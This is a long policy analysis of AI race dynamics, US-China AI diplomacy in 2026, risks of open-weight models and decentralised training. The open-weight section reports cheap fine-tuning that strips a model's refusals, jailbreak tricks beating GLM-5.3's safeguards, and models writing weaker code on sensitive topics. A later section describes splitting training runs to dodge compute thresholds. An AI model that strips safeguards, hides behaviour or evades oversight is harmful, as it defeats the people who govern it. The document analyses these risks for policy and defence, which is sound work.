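The United States now does better by holding back if China does, but it still does better by racing if China races, which makes this an assurance game. As in the RAND model, the game changes once the shared harm is larger than what a country gains by racing alone, which is 1 point in the first table.

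Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at an assurance game differently. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a country that reached AGI first might not gain a decisive advantage, or might lose control of its AI. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own. They acknowledge that these numbers may still make racing look too attractive, since human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival.

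The tables also show how much trust each country needs. If the shared harm is h points and the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, then holding back is the better choice when

p > 2/(1 + h).

The United States must be more than 67% sure that China will keep to an agreement if h is 2, but only 33% sure if h is 5. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that checks on an agreement don't have to be perfect, and can be weaker if both countries think a race would be very dangerous.

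In both tables, the countries are equals. Roussel and colleagues built a model in which one country is ahead and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They found four possible situations, depending on how bad the catastrophe would be.

- Both countries pause because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, as in the second table.
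- The leader pauses, but the country behind sees a chance to overtake it and races.

The last situation is a serious problem for anyone who wants the United States to set an example, because a pause by the leader gives the other country its chance. In the model, pausing becomes easier if winning brings less of an advantage, or if neither country is sure that superintelligence is possible.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a joint pause is becoming more realistic because more people fear a loss of control. They cite open letters, expert statements and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. But leaders' choices depend on the payoffs they believe in. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has been more measured. If Trump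 believes the shared harm is close to zero, he is still playing the first game.

### Threatening a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that if two countries can't trust each other to hold back, each could threaten to wreck the other's project. They call this mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutually assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked.

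Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a proposal in which a country that saw its rival trying to build superintelligence would first try covert sabotage. It could then use open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If both countries expected this, neither would try to build superintelligence. The threat could work even between governments that don't trust each other at all.

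MAIM faces several serious objections. Nuclear deterrence succeeds if nobody attacks, but MAIM may require a country to attack first, based on a guess about what is happening inside a building abroad. The country could easily guess wrong, especially if its rival had begun to hide some of its work. Both countries would also need to agree roughly on what counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, which is much less obvious than a missile launch.

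Cyberattacks may not do enough damage either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces, few such attacks have had a major effect. AI could also help companies find and fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit. If sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and carrying out the threat would become much more dangerous.

Even a threat that works at first might stop working, because researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power and to spread the work across many sites. A country might eventually be able to build superintelligence without a large data centre that anyone could attack. Countries might also train their AIs to outwit and overpower rivals, which seems unlikely to make AI safe.

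Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence completely, because a race could also lead to war, and MAIM might buy time for safety research and negotiations. They can't say whether deterrence or a race is more likely to end in nuclear war. This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer an agreement if one is available, and to make sure the two governments can talk quickly if it isn't.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

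The two leaders discussed AI several times in 2026. After they met in Beijing in May, both governments said they wanted a stable relationship. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their written accounts and found that the two governments meant different things by stability. The American account emphasised practical deals, while the Chinese one set out a broader doctrine.

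In July, Reuters reported that officials were planning talks about the risks of frontier models. The talks would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators took the plan as a sign that Washington feared it was falling behind. They also expected more American restrictions, which they thought would only push Chinese companies to become more self-sufficient.

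Xi visited Washington in late September. According to China's written account, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent AI misuse. The account adds that AI should always remain under human control. On 25 September the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents (*US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, The New Indian Express, 2026). It also announced an AI dialogue (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026).

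Beijing didn't comment on the channel straight away, but both governments confirmed it the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account, China repeated that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports both in *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders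 agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

The evidence for the incident channel is therefore stronger than the evidence for the agreement on military decisions, which the public knows about only from Bessent. His account may be accurate, but a spoken promise is easier to deny later than a written one, and nobody who wasn't present knows the exact terms.

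The channel could be valuable even though it doesn't slow the race. If AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would need to know quickly whether the US government had ordered the attack, and American officials would want to tell them it hadn't. China might not believe them, which is why it helps to start talking before a crisis.

None of the reported agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. "Human control" is also vague enough that both countries can accept it without changing much. A general who approves every target an AI suggests is technically in control, even if he has only a few seconds to consider each one.

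### Fear of China and regulation at home

Abiri argues that rivalry weakens regulation within each country as well as agreements between them. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race. He says this leads to "mutually assured deregulation", in which each country drops its own protections and everyone ends up less safe.

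American politicians and AI companies have argued that regulation could weaken the United States in its competition with China. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the government in 2025 that state AI laws could weaken national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China.

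China has made a smaller move in the same direction. In 2023 it removed a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, but it kept security assessments, a register of algorithms and strict controls on political content. Chinese companies therefore still face regulation, although many of the rules protect the Communist Party more than they protect the public from dangerous AI.

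It is harder to show that fear of China caused governments to regulate less. Companies often oppose regulation anyway, and competition with China gives them a patriotic argument against it. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, years before the race to build AGI with chatbots. The argument doesn't always work, either. The ten-year ban never became law, and California and New York both passed AI safety laws in 2025.

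Abiri also argues that even if the race were real, the sacrifice would be worthwhile only if speed gave a country a lasting lead, regulation caused serious delays, and reaching the frontier first made the country safer despite the extra risks. He doubts all three. His figures on the shrinking American lead are a good reason to doubt the first, subject to the reservations above about what they measure.

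His second objection is that good regulation often helps innovation, and he points out that environmental standards didn't destroy the car industry. This argument is less convincing when applied to every kind of rule. A carmaker that spends an extra year meeting environmental standards can still sell its cars, but supporters of racing fear that losing a year could mean losing everything.

Some safety rules would slow AI developers much more than others. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an accident takes a company little time, so competition with China is a weak reason to oppose such requirements. A legal limit on the speed of AI development could delay companies by months, so concern about competition with China is a much more reasonable objection to it, unless China accepts a similar limit.

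## Models anyone can download

Even if the United States and China agreed to limit the pace of AI development, neither could take back the models that companies have already published. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a month later it was still the most capable model that anyone could download. Moonshot had also made an unusual effort to make the model less useful to hackers, so it is a good test of how much a developer can do to prevent misuse before it publishes the weights and loses control of them.

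### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model on 23 October, and for the next twelve days people could use it only through Moonshot's own apps and programming interface. During that time Moonshot could supervise users and repair weak safeguards, as the developer of a closed model can. It can still do both on its own servers, but not on anyone else's. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes this loss of control as permanent. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

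The safeguards inside a model may not last either. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. OpenAI studied this risk before publishing an open model, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that an attacker could remove the refusals without making the model less capable. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a congressional report put the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, at only about $4,400. The model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

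Hardware still limits what people can do with their copies. Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, and it would take about 20 Nvidia H200 chips just to hold them in memory. Most users will therefore rent the equipment or use a hosting service, and governments can regulate both. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that any estimate of the danger should count the tools and computing power an attacker needs as well as the weights. This is a fair point about ordinary criminals, but it is less reassuring about foreign governments, which have plenty of chips, or about smaller models that run on a single machine.

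### Taking out the hacking material

As Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro, the model became steadily better at breaking into software. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the public release, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained on everything.

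The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, which is the core of many operating systems. The model had three attempts to exploit each flaw and run code of its choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained on everything | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
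| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, so Moonshot slowed the growth of a dangerous ability without stopping it. There are two likely reasons. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, and K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so the company could filter only the training data it added.

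Filtering has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out material that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to teach the models this knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training much better than models whose safeguards were added later, and their other abilities did not suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information if it was supplied with the question.

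It isn't clear that Moonshot's filtering would last as well. K3.1 Pro is about 400 times larger than the models in that study, and it was built from a model that already had some knowledge of hacking. A model trained without text about a biological virus lacks particular facts, whereas a good programmer with no security training can work out a lot from the code. Moonshot's scores are for the model as released, and nobody has published a comparable test of K3.1 Pro after an attacker has retrained it.

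Outsiders also can't check exactly what Moonshot removed, because it published the weights but not the training data. This is normal for open models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that *open source*, strictly defined, requires the data and code too. None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the information about training data that this definition requires.

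Filtering still seems worthwhile, since it is one of the few precautions that can still work after someone downloads the model. Moonshot may have had a political motive as well as a safety one, because China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier.

### How much warning the gap gives

If open models are months behind closed ones, governments have some warning. They can see what a closed model can do while its developer still controls who uses it, and prepare for when anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

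Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap using an index that combines many tests. For each open model, he counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well to the release of the open model's weights. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, but only because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The 64-day figure matters more to a government planning its defences, because anyone could already download the model during the other 29 days.

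Raschka found that the gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

The warning is most urgent for hacking, where the gap looks longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

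| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that the hacking gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and then narrowed. The two hacking estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has since widened again. Both predate the release of K3.1 Pro's weights.

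Open models lag much further behind on some tests than on others. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test data was public, but eight to ten months where it was private. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, deliberately or not. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

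Developers can use the warning as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had a similar ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but NIST also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking so far.

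Five months is enough time to find many flaws, but fixing them may take longer. A hospital with old software might take a year to install an update, and some equipment never gets one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes attacks in September and October on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model, though we can't tell whether the attacker would have failed without them.

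The warning could also start earlier. Outsiders normally count from a model's release, but Raschka notes that companies often have a model for weeks or months before releasing it. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could tell governments about a model sooner, if their agreements allow it.

### American companies and Chinese models

The South Korean case comes from a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November 2026. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. They concluded that companies use them mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading website for open models over the previous year, and the best American open model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

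Bot Mutiny describes how the three companies in the investigation use Chinese models. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. DoorDash has made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

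The chairs fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing Chinese models could also take years. That seems too pessimistic for at least one company. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

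A downloaded model also gives its maker less power than the comparison implies. Airbnb runs its copies on American infrastructure, so Alibaba can't switch them off, and an American regulator can still question Airbnb and its hosting company. The Chinese government could restrict access to later models, as it has reportedly considered, but Airbnb could keep using the ones it has.

The chairs' concern about hidden behaviour is stronger. Researchers found that certain Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. An ordinary test could easily miss this, and a company can't look for it in a model it doesn't know it is using. The chairs therefore want a standard for recording where models come from, and a list of the AI components inside each product. Both measures seem useful whichever country a model comes from. The chairs also want to ban Chinese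 models from federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, and to build American alternatives.

### What European law asks of open models

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of their training data. The Act excuses developers of most open-source models from the first two duties, but it treats the most powerful open models much like closed ones.

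They lose this exemption if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents, even if it has published the weights. K3.1 Pro could well be above this threshold, but Maier notes that Moonshot didn't state in its announcement how much computation it used. The exemption also depends on the licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't count as open source if large commercial users need a separate agreement. The House Homeland Security Committee found that some new Chinese licences require one.

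These duties are most useful before a release. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would only take down the download page, and copies people had already downloaded would remain. The Act does little about people who alter a model. Under the guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third as much computation as the original training. Someone who spent $4,400 on removing safeguards would use far less than that, though other laws would still apply to any crime they committed with the altered model.

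### The case for releasing weights

The simplest argument against publishing a powerful model is that a company can't withdraw the model once people have downloaded it, but can still publish later if it waits. This is a good reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is, although people go without something useful in the meantime.

AISI worries about misuse but accepts that open models have real benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep patients' records there. The developer can't withdraw the model or suddenly change it. Researchers can also look inside it, which some safety research requires. Mozilla's examples of local control include speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and an app that diagnoses disease in cassava plants in East Africa without an internet connection. Open models also compete with closed ones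 on price and may help prevent a few companies from controlling AI.

Many of these benefits don't require a model as powerful as K3.1 Pro. A cassava app has to fit on a phone, so a government could restrict the release of the most capable models without affecting it. The benefits to safety research depend more on the model being powerful, because researchers want to study models similar to those that might soon be dangerous.

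*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* tries to weigh the safety research that open models make possible against the harm they could cause. Its author guesses that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill an average of around 100,000 people a year. The average covers many possible outcomes, most of them much less deadly. But the author worries even more about AI taking over, and thinks open models reduce that risk by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. So a release could cause terrible harm and still reduce the total risk. Whether it would depends heavily on how much open models add to safety research, which is at least as uncertain as the number of deaths.

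Much of the argument in practice is about *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people can already do. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals relies on the same idea. Moonshot's filtering looks more impressive by this test than it did at first. By Moonshot's own figures, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at hacking, while the released version scored below it.

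How much risk a new open model appears to add depends on what its developer compares it with. Thinking Machines, an American company, asked whether its Inkling models would add to the risk from existing open models, according to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Moonshot used an easier test. It aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and points out that K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the developer of a closed model can watch for attackers and ban them. If every open developer used Moonshot's test, almost any ability could become available without those protections a few months after a closed model first had it.

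Even the stricter comparison lets small increases in risk add up across releases, the problem Williams and colleagues found in company safety frameworks. Thinking Machines calls the test important but not sufficient. If K3.1 Pro adds little danger because similar models are already available, it probably adds little benefit to safety research for the same reason.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Thinking Machines would widen access only as evidence of safety builds up, and CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the particular risks. Moonshot in effect used two stages, releasing a hosted model and then the weights twelve days later. Outsiders had some time to test the hosted model but little to discuss what they found, and Moonshot had already promised to publish the weights.

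### How openness affects the race

Nick Bostrom, who helped create the Armstrong model of racing teams, considered this question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness would mostly do good in the short term. His main worry was the period just before the most advanced AI arrives, when teams that share their code and science will probably be close together in the race, which makes caution harder. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom was more positive about openness about safety methods and goals, which helps others check a project without bringing its rivals much closer.

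If the benefits are shared, coming first is worth less, which could make racers more careful. The Armstrong model shows how the two effects might balance. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If openness halves the lead, the risk rises to 70%. If it also halves the enmity, because a team that loses will soon have the winner's AI anyway, the risk falls back to 40%. So in this model, openness makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity proportionally more than the lead.

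That seems unlikely at present, because the leading teams don't publish their models. In the September 2026 ranking that Mozilla cites, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. The formula depends on the runner-up's enmity, which determines how much risk the runner-up will take to avoid losing. A runner-up has no less reason to fear a closed leader when other teams publish their models.

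A free model two months behind the leaders may also do little to change the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, which are roughly level. It matters more for the American lead over China, which Amodei wants to use for safety work, because any Chinese developer can now start from K3.1 Pro instead of repeating Moonshot's work. If that lead is 64 days and China carries on at full speed, American companies could go at half speed for only about four months before China caught up.

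The lead could last longer if Chinese developers depend on American models. US agencies believe that six leading Chinese developers have used distillation, or training their models on the answers of American ones, on an industrial scale. If so, a slowdown in American releases would probably slow the Chinese companies too. However, the agencies are hardly neutral, and nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation.

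Open models also reduce the commercial reward for being first. AISI found that one of its long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, which got just as far. A company that can charge a high price for only a few months has less to gain from any single model. But it may hurry to release its next model, since that is the easiest way to keep charging more.

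Openness would do least to reduce the prize that governments care about most, a decisive military advantage. If a country thought that a self-improving AI could give its rival that advantage within weeks, the rival's plan to publish the model later would not reassure it, and the rival probably wouldn't publish the model anyway.

Governments are competing to supply the world's open models. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A developer with this kind of government support would have more reason to publish a model quickly rather than hold it back for safety checks.

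## Training a model across the internet

Until recently, training a model meant filling a large building with chips, which a government could find and inspect. New methods let computers that are far apart train a model together, which creates two problems for regulators. In distributed training, a single operator runs the process and may be able to hide what it is doing. Decentralised training relies on a crowd of contributors, who may have nobody in charge.

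### Why the chips normally share a building

A model learns in many small steps. At each step, every chip processes its own batch of text and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters to predict that text better. The chips then share these adjustments, called gradients, and all apply the average, so they start the next step with identical copies of the model. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips exchange updates several times a second.

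Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes. One exchange is then

10 billion × 2 bytes = 20 gigabytes = 160 gigabits.

Sending 20 gigabytes of data at each training step takes about a second or less inside a data centre, where links carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Over an internet connection of 100 megabits per second, it takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. For a run of 100,000 steps, sending the data would take about five years.

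Bigger models are harder to train over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed.

Unreliable computers are a problem too, because each step has to wait for every chip. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run was interrupted about once every three hours. Meta could replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy, but volunteers on the internet can leave whenever they like and may not come back.

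### Exchanging less often

The best-known solution comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for, say, 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round.
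4. The sites send in these differences, and the system averages them.
5. An "outer optimiser" uses the average to update the shared model. It has momentum, which means that it moves a parameter further if earlier rounds pushed it the same way.
6. Every site receives the updated model, and the next round begins.

For example, suppose a parameter starts a round at 1.00, and two sites move it to 1.30 and 1.10. The average movement is 0.20, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 1.20. If the previous few rounds had also raised it, the outer optimiser would set it slightly above 1.20.

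With the 10-billion-parameter model, exchanging once every 100 steps cuts the traffic 100-fold. Rounding each number to one byte halves what remains, for a 200-fold cut in total. Each exchange then takes 800 seconds, which averages 8 seconds per step instead of 27 minutes.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the final model could easily be worse than one trained the ordinary way. In the main DiLoCo test, which used eight sites and 500 steps per round, it was slightly better. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, the largest model in the DiLoCo paper had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

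The losses also grow with the number of sites. Using figures from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that a run across eight sites needs 1.5 times as much computation as a run at one site to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the requirement by 1.5 again, a run across n sites needs about n^0.195 times the computation of a single-site run, or about 2.5 times for 100 sites and 6 times for 10,000. The figure for 10,000 sites is a rough guess, because nobody has tested the method with anywhere near that many.

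### The runs so far

Several companies have now trained models over the internet. The table compares four of these models, using figures from Epoch AI, Avraham and colleagues, and *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The computation figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates based on the common rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of text.

| Model | Parameters | Operations | Contributors | Who could join |
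|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to about 14 at once | Approved contributors |
| Consilience (Nous Research's Psyche network) | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Number unclear | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, on the Bittensor blockchain) | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | At least 70, up to 20 at once | Anyone with enough chips |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 machines, about 60 at once | Anyone whose machine passed the company's checks |

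Covenant-72B was the most open to anonymous contributors. They joined under blockchain identities and could earn tokens for their work. Lidin and colleagues can say only that there were at least 70, because these identities sometimes change hands. To keep out cheats, a program called a validator tested whether contributions improved the model and chose which ones to use. It marked down any contribution that helped more with random text than with the contributor's assigned text, because the contributor had probably copied someone else's work.

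The contributors exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. Each exchange took 70 seconds and followed 20 minutes of training, so the chips were busy about 94% of the time. INTELLECT-1 had spent over eight minutes on each exchange, although its model was a seventh of the size.

The finished Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly more than the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would get. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026, which seems fair.

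The training was nominally open to anyone, but each contributor was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. DiLoCo and similar methods require every site to have enough memory for the whole model, which rules out ordinary graphics cards.

Pluralis avoided this requirement by cutting its model into seven stages. Each machine held one stage, and the results passed from stage to stage over the internet. Normally each transfer would have been 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the model so that these results could be 100 times smaller. During the 40-day run in May and June 2026, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When a large group left together, training recovered within a few thousand steps. For the same computing power, the run processed 63% as much text as a comparable run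 in a data centre.

Pluralis accepted mostly consumer graphics cards, to show that it didn't need data-centre chips. But half of the contributed machines had about 500 gigabytes of memory or more, many times as much as a normal home computer. Many of them were probably rented servers rather than home gaming computers.

Prime Intellect has also used the internet for reinforcement learning, which suits slow connections because most of the work is generating attempts at tasks. Computers can do this separately. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to further train an existing model of 32 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues point out that the resulting model seemed to do worse on some tests than the original, though training over the internet may not have been the cause. For its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster.

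### How far it could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4 had taken about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest training runs over the internet. But the computation used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

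The 2026 runs in the table fall below that trend. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computation as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used less than INTELLECT-1, though Pluralis was testing its system rather than trying to set a record.

Epoch AI doubts that slow connections will prevent much larger training runs. Some of the difficulty eases as models grow. Avraham and colleagues calculate that doubling a model's width doubles the data passing between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

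Getting enough chips is harder. About 100 machines, including the company's own, were training Pluralis-8B at any time. Even if a larger network had been just as efficient, Pluralis would have needed roughly 32,000 machines to reach 10²⁵ operations in the same 40 days, and a frontier run would need far more.

Epoch AI used two earlier projects to estimate how much computing power a training network might attract. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth around $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI chips would pay for a frontier training run. Bitcoin is the more generous comparison because miners expect to make money, and a training network would have to offer its participants something similar. Epoch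 AI concludes that networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

For now, models trained over the internet are some distance behind the best, but they could still matter to a regulator. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. One more year of 20-fold growth would bring an internet training run to that threshold.

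### One operator with many sites

Large companies spread training over several data centres mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build enormous single sites first. Such a run would not be much harder to govern than one in a single building, since the sites would still be huge and their owners would be known.

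Operators that want to hide are harder to govern. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run into pieces that are each too small to attract attention. Criminals similarly split cash deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit.

Whether splitting a training run across sites avoids a legal threshold depends on what the threshold measures. The EU's AI Act counts all the computation that goes into a model, so a developer has the same duties whether it uses one site or fifty, although splitting the run might help it avoid getting caught.

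A limit that applies to each data centre or cloud customer is much easier to get around, because every piece of the run may be within the rules. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* made this argument about an American plan to have cloud companies check the identity of customers with large training jobs. A developer might need to split its run into only three or four pieces to stay below the limit at every facility. Applying the limit to the combined pieces would work only if someone knew they belonged to the same run.

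Another remedy is a much lower limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposed treaty under which countries would register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A related paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), warns that developers could still arrange their hardware to evade registration.

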